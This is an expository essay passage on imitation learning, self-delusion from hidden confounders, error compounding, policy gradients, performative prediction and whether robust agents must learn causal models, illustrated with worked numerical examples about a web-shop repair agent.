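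This requires an expert who is available during training, and her old records can't replace her. Suppose she opened box 1 in a recorded game, but the model opens box 2. The record doesn't show what would have happened after that move. Splicing in another record that starts with box 2 would be wrong, because the prize was probably somewhere else in that game. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem would persist even if the data contained every possible sequence of moves. In 2021 they considered it an open question how to learn such a policy from records alone, and thought it would require assumptions about the hidden variable.

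Later work mostly replaces the expert with another kind of interaction. Swamy and Choudhury prove that training on the model's own attempts teaches it to recover from early bad choices, even without an expert to ask. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) has the imitator explore with its own policy and use the resulting data to learn how to infer the hidden variable. It also proposes a theoretical method for learning from recorded data alone. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that methods for a hidden context that stays the same throughout an episode have required an interactive demonstrator, an interactive simulator or both.

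Language adds a complication because the same word can be evidence, when it comes from the user, or an action, when it comes from the model. Ortega and colleagues recommend thinking of these as two different symbols. A history of three binary symbols can then take 64 forms instead of eight, and the model has to learn the right continuation for each. Chat systems mark who wrote each turn, but this helps only if the model has learned in training to draw different conclusions from the user's text and its own.

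Often none of this is needed, because the context already reveals the hidden fact. Suppose a note on the table makes it 99% certain that the prize is in box 1. After a frog appears in box 1, the deluded model gives that box a probability of 0.996, while the correct value is 0.961, so the deluded model and a correct one would nearly always act alike. Ortega and colleagues expect observations in many practical domains to be rich enough to reveal the hidden fact. The danger arises when the context is ambiguous and the agent can't find out more.

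### Good moves that usually fail

A hidden fact about the player can mislead a model much as a hidden fact about the world can. In chess, giving up the queen occasionally wins by force if the player finds the right moves afterwards. But most people who lose their queen early have blundered and go on to lose. Suppose we use a model trained on ordinary games to play White by asking it to continue a game that White wins. The model will tend to avoid the sacrifice, even if it would have found the winning moves afterwards, because White rarely wins after losing the queen early in the games it was trained on.

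Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. The model predicts the results of a move from how the players in its data would have continued, although the model itself will be choosing the later moves. Their example is a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A heart on the first move wins half the time, whatever follows, and everything else loses. The players in the training data choose at random, so they win a quarter of the games that they start with a diamond and half of those that they start with a heart. The share of winning games that start with a diamond is therefore

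P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓.

A model that imitates winning games starts with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, it always wins, because it has learned that every winning game that starts with a diamond continues with two more. The model has perfect information about the game and has learned its data accurately, but it still plays the worse opening two times out of three.

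More games by random players wouldn't change the ⅓. Games played by the model would. Suppose its developers let it play, keep the games it wins, train it on those and repeat. The formula then gives these results:

| | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 38% |
| Model trained on them, imitating winners | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
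| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |
| After four rounds | 89% | 94% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges on an optimal policy. In each round, training multiplies the probability of an action by its chance of leading to a win, so the model increasingly chooses the best final moves. Once it plays the last move well, the chance of winning after each second-to-last move reflects good play from there, so the model learns to choose well at that step too, and so on back to the start. The proof assumes a finite game in which the model sees the full state, a reward of win or lose at the end, and exact training in every round. It also assumes that the model starts by giving every action some probability, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. A move that starts with a tiny probability may take a very long time to become common.

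Retraining on the model's own games also removes self-delusion. In the new records of the prize-and-frog game, the model finds the prize in half the boxes it opens, so a model trained on them learns a probability of ½. This works only if the environment supplies the real outcome and the hidden fact doesn't depend on the model's choice. Retraining without real outcomes does harm. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is simply added to the next training set, learning from it will only confirm the model's delusions. For example, adding a million model-written pages that name Maxwell as a paper's author doesn't help unless someone checks who wrote the paper.

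Douglas and colleagues tested both effects in small experiments. For self-delusion, they used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game, while the other five changed and only the expert players knew them. A small transformer trained on expert games learned to set the first ten, guessed the rest, and then predicted that the lock would open. The researchers measured the delusion by how far the model's probabilities for the lock opening were from the true ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after training on the model's own games. Complete certainty about an event that has a one in four chance would score 1.39.

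After this training, the model largely stopped falsely predicting success, but it opened the lock in only 17.1% of games, compared with 16.3% before. Trying five of the 32 possible settings of the last switches would succeed about 16% of the time, so the retrained model probably still didn't search much. The expert games were still useful, since a model trained on random play alone succeeded in only 0.05% of games.

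The other experiment used noughts and crosses. The researchers trained a model on all 255,168 possible games, asked it for wins against an opponent who moved at random, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. Counting a draw as half a win, its score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. Its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. In theory, incoherence is guaranteed to decline only in the limit, so the rise doesn't refute the theory, but the experiment doesn't show that the play improved because the incoherence fell. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may be part of why reinforcement learning from human feedback makes language models more capable, but they haven't tested this on full-scale language models.

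### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Even a model that sees everything the expert saw can drift, mistake by mistake, away from the situations in the expert's records. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast such errors can compound. Suppose the imitator chooses wrongly with a probability of ε in the situations that the expert meets, the job has T steps, and each step costs something between 0 and 1. Then the imitator's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

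εT².

The reasoning is simple. The imitator has T opportunities to make its first mistake, each with a probability of at most about ε, and after that it may get everything wrong for up to T steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is also the largest cost a job of 100 steps can have. So a model that is right 99% of the time on the expert's records has no guarantee at all. What happens in practice depends on how easily it can get back on course:

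| After a mistake, the imitator... | Expected bad steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| is back on course at the next step | 1 |
| stays off course until another mistake happens to put it right | 29 |
| never gets back | 37 |

The 29 comes from a formula for predicting sequences from earlier work by Kääriäinen, as given in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). When ε is small enough that mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the job roughly quadruples the number of bad steps in the last two rows.

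Ross and colleagues propose a way around this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on records of the expert's actions, then does the task itself. The expert reviews the situations the learner reached and labels each with the action she would have taken. The learner adds these examples to its data, retrains on all of it and repeats the process. After a few rounds, the data include situations that the learner's mistakes lead to and the actions the expert would take to recover. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods.

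The corresponding bound on the extra cost is

uεT,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If she can always put things right within one step's worth of cost, u is 1 and the bound for the same job is 1 instead of 100. But u can be as large as T. When a restart has destroyed the database and there is no backup, the expert's advice on what to do next is worth little, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation.

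The comparison between 100 and 1 also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε means different things in the two bounds. It is the error rate in the expert's situations in the first bound, and in the learner's own, messier situations in the second. A learner that errs 1% of the time in the expert's situations may well err 3% of the time in its own, which would raise the second bound to 3, still far below 100.

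DAgger closely resembles counterfactual teaching because in both, an expert corrects the learner in situations that the learner's own actions created. Ortega and colleagues explain that the corrections are needed for different reasons. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, and a perfect predictor wouldn't need it. But when the expert knows something the learner can't see, the corrections remain necessary however large the model is and however many records it has.

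### When the length of the job stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the εT² bound doesn't in general rule out plain imitation for long tasks, although for years it was a standard reason to think that imitation couldn't work for them. The paper studies plain imitation from records, which the field calls "behaviour cloning", using the same logarithmic loss that developers use to pretrain language models.

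Their argument counts whole jobs instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choices at least once during a job. Until the first departure, the two pass through the same situations, so ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting. A job without a departure loses nothing, and a job with one loses at most R, the largest total reward that a job can yield. The expected loss is therefore at most Rρ. With n recorded jobs, the logarithmic loss brings this down to the order of

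R log|Π| / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies that the learner can represent. The length of the job doesn't appear. If every step earns a reward, R grows in proportion to the length, and the loss then grows linearly with it instead of with its square.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who take the error rate per step as given. A learner with enough records to complete 99% of its 100-step jobs without a mistake has an error rate of only about 0.01% per step, so εT² is about 1. Longer jobs also contain more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as jobs get longer. Under the assumptions of Foster and colleagues, no interactive method, including DAgger, improves on the dependence on length for all classes of policies.

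The assumptions are that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, that it uses the same parameters at every step, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Transformers satisfy the second assumption, but the third is false for most human behaviour. If the expert's choices vary and every step earns a reward, the number of records needed can again grow with the square of the length, though the same is then true of interactive methods. If the learner can only approximate the expert, the remaining error per step can again be multiplied by the length of the job, depending on the kind of mismatch between them.

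The theorem does not apply to the game with the prize and the frog, because the expert there bases her actions on Θ and a learner who cannot see Θ cannot follow the same policy. So the theorem removes much of the case against plain imitation when the records show everything relevant, but it does not solve the problem of self-delusion.

In experiments by Foster and colleagues, increasing the task length from 50 to 500 steps made little difference to the results for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. In their one text task, where a small GPT-2 model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, the loss increased with length. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy, and they point out as evidence that the weights of the expert network grew as well. That is plausible, but agents' long jobs are usually also more complicated than their short ones.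 A repair that takes 500 commands is rarely ten repetitions of one that takes 50, so the bracket task is probably the better guide to how length affects agents.

Foster and colleagues also describe cases in which interaction helps for reasons other than length. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but a wrong first move is easy to correct. A learner that has only the expert's records needs a great many of them to get the first move right, while one that can ask the expert about its own mistakes soon learns the correction. In another, the learner has two candidate policies for the expert, and visiting a certain place would immediately show which is right. The expert never goes there because she already knows what to do, so the learner can't discover the place from her records. DAgger doesn't find it either, because the expert never recommends going. Only a learner that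 deliberately explores will benefit. Foster and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived, but similar situations are fairly common in practice. An engineer who knows which services are fragile doesn't look it up before each restart, so her logs contain no lookups to imitate.

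## What a learner finds out by acting, and what it misses

An agent that picks its own actions can base its choices only on what it observes and any randomness in its software. So among cases that look the same to the agent, no hidden fact makes one action more likely than another, much as no hidden fact influenced the coin toss that decided who took aspirin. The average result of an action in those cases therefore estimates the action's effect. This is the strongest form of the reply to the argument from hidden common causes, and it doesn't require the model to have any concept of causation.

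Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, work out the condition behind it, which they call action sufficiency. The learner has to observe everything that influenced the action, apart from noise that influences nothing else. If O stands for its observations and A for the action, then

P(outcome | O, A) = P(outcome | O, do(A)).

If O already fixes the causes of the action, cutting the action's links to them changes nothing. This holds even if hidden facts affect the outcome, as long as they can affect the action only through O.

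Suppose the engineers at the web shop restart the service when the memory graph shows a leak, and otherwise undo the latest software update (a "rollback"). The agent can't see the graph. The figures are illustrative.

| | Memory leak | Other fault |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults | 20% | 80% |
| What the engineers do | restart | roll back |
| Shop recovers after a restart | 90% | 15% |
| Shop recovers after a rollback | 40% | 65% |

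In the engineers' logs, the shop recovers after 90% of restarts and 65% of rollbacks, so a model trained on the logs prefers restarts. When the agent chooses without seeing the graph, the results are very different:

P(recovery | do(restart)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30

P(recovery | do(rollback)) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.60.

The agent can learn that rollbacks work twice as often by trying both actions, even if nobody tells it that the memory graph exists. But it only learns the best policy for an agent that can't see the graph. The engineers fix 70% of faults, and the agent can't match that unless it sees the graph or something else that shows the same fact.

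### How the update uses the results

Many RL algorithms learn by *policy gradient*, which means that they adjust the policy's parameters, here called w, in the direction that raises the average reward. An attempt at a job is a sequence τ (tau) of situations s and actions a. If π is the policy, the probability of the attempt is

P(τ) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

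Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum of three kinds of term: how the job starts, what the agent chooses and how the environment responds. Only the agent's choices depend on w. The other terms therefore disappear when we take the slope with respect to w (written ∇), as the proof in *Policy Gradient with Second Order Momentum* (2025) sets out line by line:

∇ log P(τ) = ∇ log π(a₀ | s₀) + ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + …

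The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this fact to derive the slope of the average reward J, where R(τ) is the total reward of an attempt:

∇J = average over attempts of R(τ) × [∇ log π(a₀ | s₀) + ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + …].

The learner acts and the environment produces the result, so the learner doesn't need a formula to calculate what the environment would do.

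In the repair example, the agent makes one choice per job. Let p be the probability of a restart and w its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). As w increases, ln p rises at a rate of 1 − p and ln(1 − p) falls at a rate of p. Suppose the agent starts with p = 0.8, because restarts looked better in the logs, and gets a reward of 1 if the shop recovers and 0 otherwise.

| What happens | Probability | Reward × slope |
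|---|---|---|
| Restart, shop recovers | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 1 × 0.2 = +0.2 |
| Restart, shop stays down | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0 |
| Rollback, shop recovers | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 1 × (−0.8) = −0.8 |
| Rollback, shop stays down | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0 |

The average is 0.24 × 0.2 − 0.12 × 0.8 = −0.048, so training lowers w and the agent restarts less often. The agent tries rollbacks only a quarter as often as restarts, but each successful rollback moves w four times as far, so how often the agent tries each action doesn't distort the comparison.

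*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives the same slope in a more intuitive form, as the probability of an action times the difference between its average reward and the overall average, which is 0.36 here. That gives 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.36) = −0.048 for restarts and 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.36) = +0.048 for rollbacks. If each update adds ten times the average slope to w, the share of restarts falls from 80% to 71%, 57%, 39%, 24% and 15% over five updates. Real updates are noisier because they use a limited number of attempts. If the agent learned from the recovery rates in the engineers' logs instead of its own, the slope would be 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.65) = +0.04, and the agent would restart even more.

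### When logs are good enough

Logs of someone else's actions usually fail the condition because that person saw something the learner can't see. Schulte and Poupart give an example from sport. A player and a goalkeeper each have a 50% chance of being healthy. The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the goalkeeper is injured. A coach learns from match records that include positions but not injuries. Half of the recorded shots score. If the coach orders everyone close to the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots will score, because half the players are injured and injured players never score. Ordering a shot from a player close to the goal who has just decided against one is useless, since only injured players hold back there. Players who learn from their own shots don't have this problem, because they know whether they are injured.

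A learner can rely on logs of another agent's actions if it sees everything that agent saw. Schulte and Poupart mention AlphaGo, a Go program whose training began with records of masters' games. The whole position is visible in Go, so the program had access to the same information about the board as the master. The records are therefore enough to learn how a move changes the board, but not quite enough to learn how it affects who wins, since a master who plays a risky move often has a follow-up in mind, and this plan influences both the move and the result.

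The records can also come from earlier versions of the learner, if those versions had the same observations. So this part of the reply doesn't require strictly on-policy data.

Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent knows the causes of its own actions. They contrast such an agent with Bareinboim's example of a gambler who doesn't realise that drink is influencing his bets, and point out that a computer program's interface defines its possible inputs. This seems right for a running program, but the training data may not include all of those inputs. If a repair agent looked at the memory graph and its developers stored only its commands, a model trained on those commands would have the same problem as one trained on the engineers' logs. The training record needs to include what influenced the actions, and developers can easily lose that information when they shorten records to save space.

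### Knowing that an action works and knowing why

After enough practice, the agent knows that restarts fix 30% of faults and rollbacks fix 60%, but it has never tried both on the same fault. Suppose doing both fixes every fault that either would have fixed alone. Then the success rate could be anything from 60%, if restarts only fix faults that rollbacks also fix, to 90%, if the two fix entirely different faults. Knowing the separate success rates for leaks and other faults narrows this range to between 70% and 84%. But if a restart can interrupt a rollback halfway, the combination may do worse than either action alone.

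The agent has learned the *value* of each action, which is the average reward that follows it. To predict the effect of the combination, it would have to know the *mechanism*, which is what parts of the system each action changes and how those parts interact.

A learner can also get something in between, which is a prediction of the state that each of its actions leads to. The equality that Schulte and Poupart prove covers the next state of the environment as well as the reward, so an agent can learn these predictions from its own actions and then chain them. Suppose a rollback leaves the shop with the old software running and the memory full. If the agent has restarted the service from that state before, it can predict the result of a rollback followed by a restart without having tried the sequence. To make predictions from a state it has never visited, it needs to know how the separate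 parts of the state change.

Policy gradient trains none of this directly. A large network may come to represent mechanisms because they help it earn reward, but the update strengthens whatever choices led to success, regardless of why the network made them. Ma and Narayanan write that an understanding of causality arises naturally as an agent predicts, perceives and interacts. The two-action learner interacts, gets feedback and improves, but it ends up with only a value for w. Ma and Narayanan also require an internal model of the world, and their argument seems to depend largely on that requirement.

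Knowing the mechanism also lets an agent learn more from each attempt. In the sports example, suppose a healthy player close to the goal passes instead of shooting, and the team scores a moment later. The goalkeeper must have been injured, so a shot would have scored too. Before the goal, the player could only have put the chance of scoring with a shot at one half. Schulte and Poupart show that answering such hindsight questions requires a causal model, even when all the data come from the learner's own actions. They cite 2024 work by Sun and colleagues in which using answers to such questions as additional training data sped up learning.

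This matters because practice takes a lot of resources. The post *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* argues that developers have been scaling the wrong thing, and that models should learn to predict what they observe after their own actions. One reader objected that reinforcement learning uses data far less efficiently than pretraining. An agent that runs a hundred commands and receives one number at the end does learn little from them. If it predicted the output of every command, as the post suggests, it would get feedback a hundred times per job and learn more about how the system works.

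### What practice leaves out

The policy-gradient update weights each action by its probability, so an action that the agent never tries has no influence on training. Suppose that switching to a backup server would fix 95% of faults, but the agent tries this only once in 10,000 attempts on average. There is a 90% chance that it won't switch servers in the next thousand attempts. In that case, training could make the agent very good at rollbacks without teaching it to switch servers.

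A learner can also abandon an action too early, as *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) explains. Take a crude learner that adds the points an action earns to that action's log-odds. A restart always earns one point and a rollback always earns two. If the learner tries a restart first, another restart becomes more likely, and with each further restart the chance of a rollback shrinks exponentially. A learner that starts with even odds has about a 30% chance of never trying a rollback. Ordinary policy gradient is safer because its steps contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the action taken, so they get smaller as p approaches 1. The chance of trying something else then falls slowly enough that the learner will eventually try it, though this can take a long time.

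Trying different actions separates the effects of the actions, but it doesn't separate features of the situation that always occur together. Suppose the repair agent now sees both the memory graph and a red banner that nearly always appears when there is a leak. In training, the banner is wrong for 1% of faults. In those cases, following it instead of the graph lowers the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points (from 90% to 40% if there is a leak and from 65% to 15% if there isn't). Averaged over all faults, the reduction is half a percentage point, which noise can easily hide. If a new dashboard makes the banner wrong half the time, the average reduction is 25 points. If the banner is never wrong in training, following the banner and following the graph earn exactly the same reward, however long the agent practises.

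*Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) describes the same danger in learning from logs, where a policy that relies on such a correlation may falsely appear optimal if most of the training data contain it. An agent that acts for itself has an advantage only if it can make the features vary, for instance by switching the banner off.

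Delayed results cause two problems. The first is that the reward covers only what happens before the attempt ends. If training scores the shop ten minutes after a repair, a command that stops the nightly backups earns the same reward as one that leaves them running. Longer attempts would catch this, but the second problem is that the basic update weights every choice in an attempt by the same total reward, so it takes many attempts to tell which choices mattered. Suppose a job contains a hundred yes-or-no choices that the agent makes at random, and only one of them matters, raising the chance of success from 50% to 60%. It takes about 400 attempts for this difference to reach two standard errors, and by then four or five of the other 99 choices will seem to matter as much by chance. Many algorithms also give less weight to later rewards. If each step reduces the weight by 1%, a result that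 arrives 500 steps later counts for less than a hundredth of an immediate one.

Practice is least useful for mistakes that the agent can make only once. Suppose 1% of restarts destroy the database. A hundred restarts in a row still have a 37% chance of going well, and the agent would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage. On the live shop, every restart before the disaster makes restarting look safer. In a sandbox, the agent can destroy the database as often as necessary, but it learns about the sandbox's database, which may be more or less fragile than the real one. Text is often a better source here, because a model that has read how interrupted writes can damage a database has a reason to be careful before its first restart.

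What an agent learns from experience also goes out of date when its environment changes. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a delivery rover that learned its policy in cities with temperate weather and then has to work with different friction and visibility. A conventional planner can't identify what has changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan propose a causal model that splits the environment into separate mechanisms and treats each change as an intervention on some of them. The agent updates its beliefs about the current state and the change together. They prove that planning keeps the mathematical form that standard methods rely on, even when the agent doesn't know which change has occurred. But they report no experiments, and they assume the agent already has the causal model. Richens and Everitt have proved theorems about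 whether an agent must have learned such a model to be robust.

Even with the right model, the agent may not be able to tell which change has happened. Ceriscioli and Mohan imagine a fair coin that somebody alters so that it lands heads 75% of the time. The change could turn half of the tails into heads, or it could turn all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both produce 75% heads, so no number of tosses of this coin will distinguish them. But if the coin had originally landed heads 90% of the time, the first change would produce 95% heads and the second 55%. An agent that has fully adapted to a change in one place may therefore still be badly wrong about its effects elsewhere.

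### When the world responds to the policy

The environment's response dropped out of the policy-gradient formula because it didn't depend on w. This is correct as long as people react only to what the agent does during the job. But if they react to what they have come to expect of the agent, as the shop's staff do when they learn to complain early, the response depends on w and can't be dropped.

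Perdomo and colleagues define a prediction model's *performative risk* as its average loss on D(θ), the cases that result from the model's own use. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that result from using this one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that the data a stable model induces cannot refute its optimality.

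Their coin example can model the bank whose interest rates push up defaults. Each loan applicant has a feature x, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and y is 1 if the applicant defaults. The model predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θx, while the true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x, and the loss is the squared error. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, 60% of applicants with x = +1 default if the bank treats everybody alike (θ = 0).

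Retraining fits the model to the data that the last version produced, so

next θ = μ + εθ.

Starting from 0, this gives 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and so on, and settles at μ / (1 − ε) = 0.143. But the average loss of a model in use is

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

| | θ | Predicted defaults, x = +1 | Actual defaults, x = +1 | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
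| Optimal model | 0.25 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The feedback favors the stable model, even though the optimal model is better. The stable model's predictions match the outcomes perfectly, while the optimal model looks overconfident, so an analyst at the bank would probably want to correct it. On the data from the optimal model, θ = 0.175 has a loss of only 0.2194, so the bank switches to it. The applicants then respond to the new model, the actual loss is 0.2273, and further retraining takes the bank back to 0.143.

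Retraining ignores the effect of θ on the data. It uses the slope of the loss with the data held fixed, which is zero at the stable point. Including the effect adds −2εθ to the slope, or about −0.086 at that point. The full slope is therefore negative, so a higher θ would reduce the loss.

More applicants with x = +1 default under the optimal model, so its lower loss doesn't mean that anyone is better off. The bank also can't tell from the data whether it should use a model at all. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't include the case without a deployed model, so it can't define the effect of deploying one.

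The condition under which they guarantee that repeated retraining converges is

ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. The curvature of the loss is at least γ, so a higher γ means the data determine the best model more firmly. And β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example γ/β is 1, so each round cuts the distance to 30% of what it was.

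If the condition fails, retraining may cycle between models without settling on one. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it predicts less. This could happen with a model that forecasts faults for staff who prevent any fault they expect. After a forecast of 1 there is no fault, so retraining produces a forecast of 0. The staff then relax, a fault occurs, and the next forecast is 1 again. Every version makes the largest possible error, and the best available forecast is a constant 1/2.

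The difference between stable and optimal models matters more when the response is stronger. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close when ε is small and the loss is curved enough and not too sensitive to the data. However, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for reducing the performative risk directly.

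A learner can still find the better model through interaction, but it has to experiment with the whole policy. If the bank used θ = 0.2 for long enough, it would see a loss of 0.2260, lower than the stable model's. Each value of θ it tries requires a full deployment.

The repair agent faces the same difficulty. Because it restarts at the first complaint, the staff complain about even small glitches, which nearly always go away after a restart, so its success rate is excellent. If it sometimes waits instead, it will learn that most of these glitches go away on their own. But to learn that its own habit causes so many of the complaints, it would have to restart less readily for several weeks, so that the staff have time to change their habits too.

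## Whether robust action requires a causal model

A repair agent that has learned from its own attempts knows how often restarts and rollbacks work in the shop where it practised, but may not know why they work. Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that influences its score.

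### The decisions and the changes

In their setting, an agent makes one decision and receives one score, which also depends on other variables, some of which the agent sees. Its decision cannot affect any of these other variables. For example, the web shop might have an agent that only diagnoses faults. It answers "leak" or "no leak" and gets a point if it's right, and its answer doesn't change whether there is a leak.

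The changes are *local interventions*, which alter a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. The rule may fix the variable at one value, shift every value by the same amount, or swap yes and no. Installing the old software on every server is a local intervention, but installing it only on the busy servers isn't, because the rule then depends on how busy a server is. Richens and Everitt chose this restriction to define the changes without knowing what causes what. They also allow mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens at random. They exclude changes to the agent's goal.

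Someone tells the agent what has changed, but the agent can't practise after the change. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She can't prescribe at random to see what happens, so she has to rely on what she knows about the treatment, the diseases and their symptoms. Being told about the change makes the task easier, so an agent that wasn't told would need at least the same knowledge.

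Finally, there must be no single decision that is best under all circumstances. If an agent got a point for answering "leak" whatever the fault was, it could always give that answer and be perfectly robust without knowing anything.

### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof imagines an observer who can describe any change to the agent and see which decision it makes. Suppose 20% of faults would be leaks if every server had the old software. The observer doesn't know this figure, but can find it from the agent's answers:

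1. The observer tells the agent that every server now has the old software. The agent answers "no leak", so the share of leaks must be below half.
2. The observer picks a second intervention that makes the other answer right, such as causing a leak on every server.
3. The observer mixes the two. With probability q, the server gets the old software, and otherwise it gets a leak. The chance of a leak is then 0.2q + (1 − q), or 1 − 0.8q.
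4. The observer varies q until the agent's answer switches. This happens when both answers are equally good, which is when 1 − 0.8q = ½, so q = 0.625.
5. The observer writes p for the unknown 20% and solves pq + (1 − q) = ½. This gives p = 1 − 1/(2q) = 0.2.

The observer then repeats this with the new software. This time the agent first answers "leak", so the second intervention prevents all leaks. If the answer switches at q = 0.833, then pq = ½, so p = 0.6. The new software therefore raises the share of leaks from 20% to 60%. A hidden common cause can't explain the difference, because someone imposed the software in both cases.

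Once the observer knows how leaks depend on their direct causes, Richens and Everitt repeat this for the variables that influence those causes. The observer fixes the variables that aren't on the path to the score, so a change can reach the score only through links that are already known. Each switching point then gives an equation with one unknown. The intuition, according to *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, is that to control the score despite disturbances, an agent has to take account of how the direct causes of the score work, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

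Theorem 1 states the result for agents that always choose optimally. For almost all tasks of this kind, their policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the score, including those the agent never sees. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters, such as when a variable changes the spread of the score but leaves its average exactly the same.

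Theorem 2 allows for some regret. Suppose the agent may lose up to five percentage points (δ = 0.05). Near the switching point the two answers are almost equally good, so the agent can switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656. The observer's estimate of the 20% then falls between 16% and 24%. In general, when regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. The observer can also miss weak causal links altogether. If the new software raised the share of leaks only from 20% to 25%, the agent could switch at q = 0.65 for both versions, and the observer would see no difference.

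Theorem 3 shows the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret for any score that depends on the modelled variables. Ceriscioli and Mohan assume a causal model from the start for the delivery rover's planner, which relies on this direction, from causal model to policy.

Richens and Everitt also tried the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two decisions and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They recovered the graph and the probabilities from policies with different amounts of regret, and compared the errors with those of random guessing. The experiment tests whether the method works in very small systems, but it isn't evidence that training produces agents with such policies.

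### What it means to have learned the model

The theorems are about what information an agent contains. A huge table listing the right policy for every possible mixture would satisfy them, because an observer could reconstruct the causal model from it, even though nothing in the table looks like a causal graph. An agent could likewise contain all the information in a causal model without being able to answer a question about causes.

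The result could be called nearly circular, since an agent that knows the best response to every intervention must know something about interventions. Richens and Everitt respond that the policies concern only one score, yet determine the relations between variables that the agent can't see, which does seem surprising. But much of the theorem's strength comes from how many changes the agent must handle. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, swap its values, fix it at yes, or fix it at no. Ten such variables allow about a million combinations, not counting mixtures of them.

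So a good record on a few hundred tests doesn't show that a language model has learned a causal model in this sense. The theorem applies only if the language model's regret is low over the whole set of changes, and it gives no reason to think any current language model meets that condition.

A narrow job may also need very little causal knowledge. Suppose the diagnosing agent can see which software a server has, and only the number of servers with the new version ever changes. The agent then needs just the 20% and the 60%, and doesn't need to know who installs updates or why. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

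They argue that if a controller is capable and robust enough, people can always extract an understandable causal model of the system it controls. This would be useful because accurate predictions don't always help people understand a system. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts protein structures accurately, but a study they cite found that it hadn't improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. Extracting a causal model may be possible in principle, but it requires knowing how the controller responds to a very large number of changes, many of them to variables that people may not have identified yet.

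### When the decision changes the environment

The diagnosing agent leaves the fault as it is, whereas a repair agent changes the shop with every command. This debate is about repair agents, but Richens and Everitt's theorems don't cover them, because the theorems assume that the agent's decision can't affect the fault. That assumption simplifies the equations, since the chance of a leak is then the same whichever answer the agent gives. A restart and a rollback, however, lead to different situations, so comparing them involves the probabilities of the consequences of each. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplified the proofs.

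Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the result extends to mediated tasks, where the decision affects the score by changing the environment. In a workshop paper from the same year, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, they also describe an algorithm for recovering the causal model.

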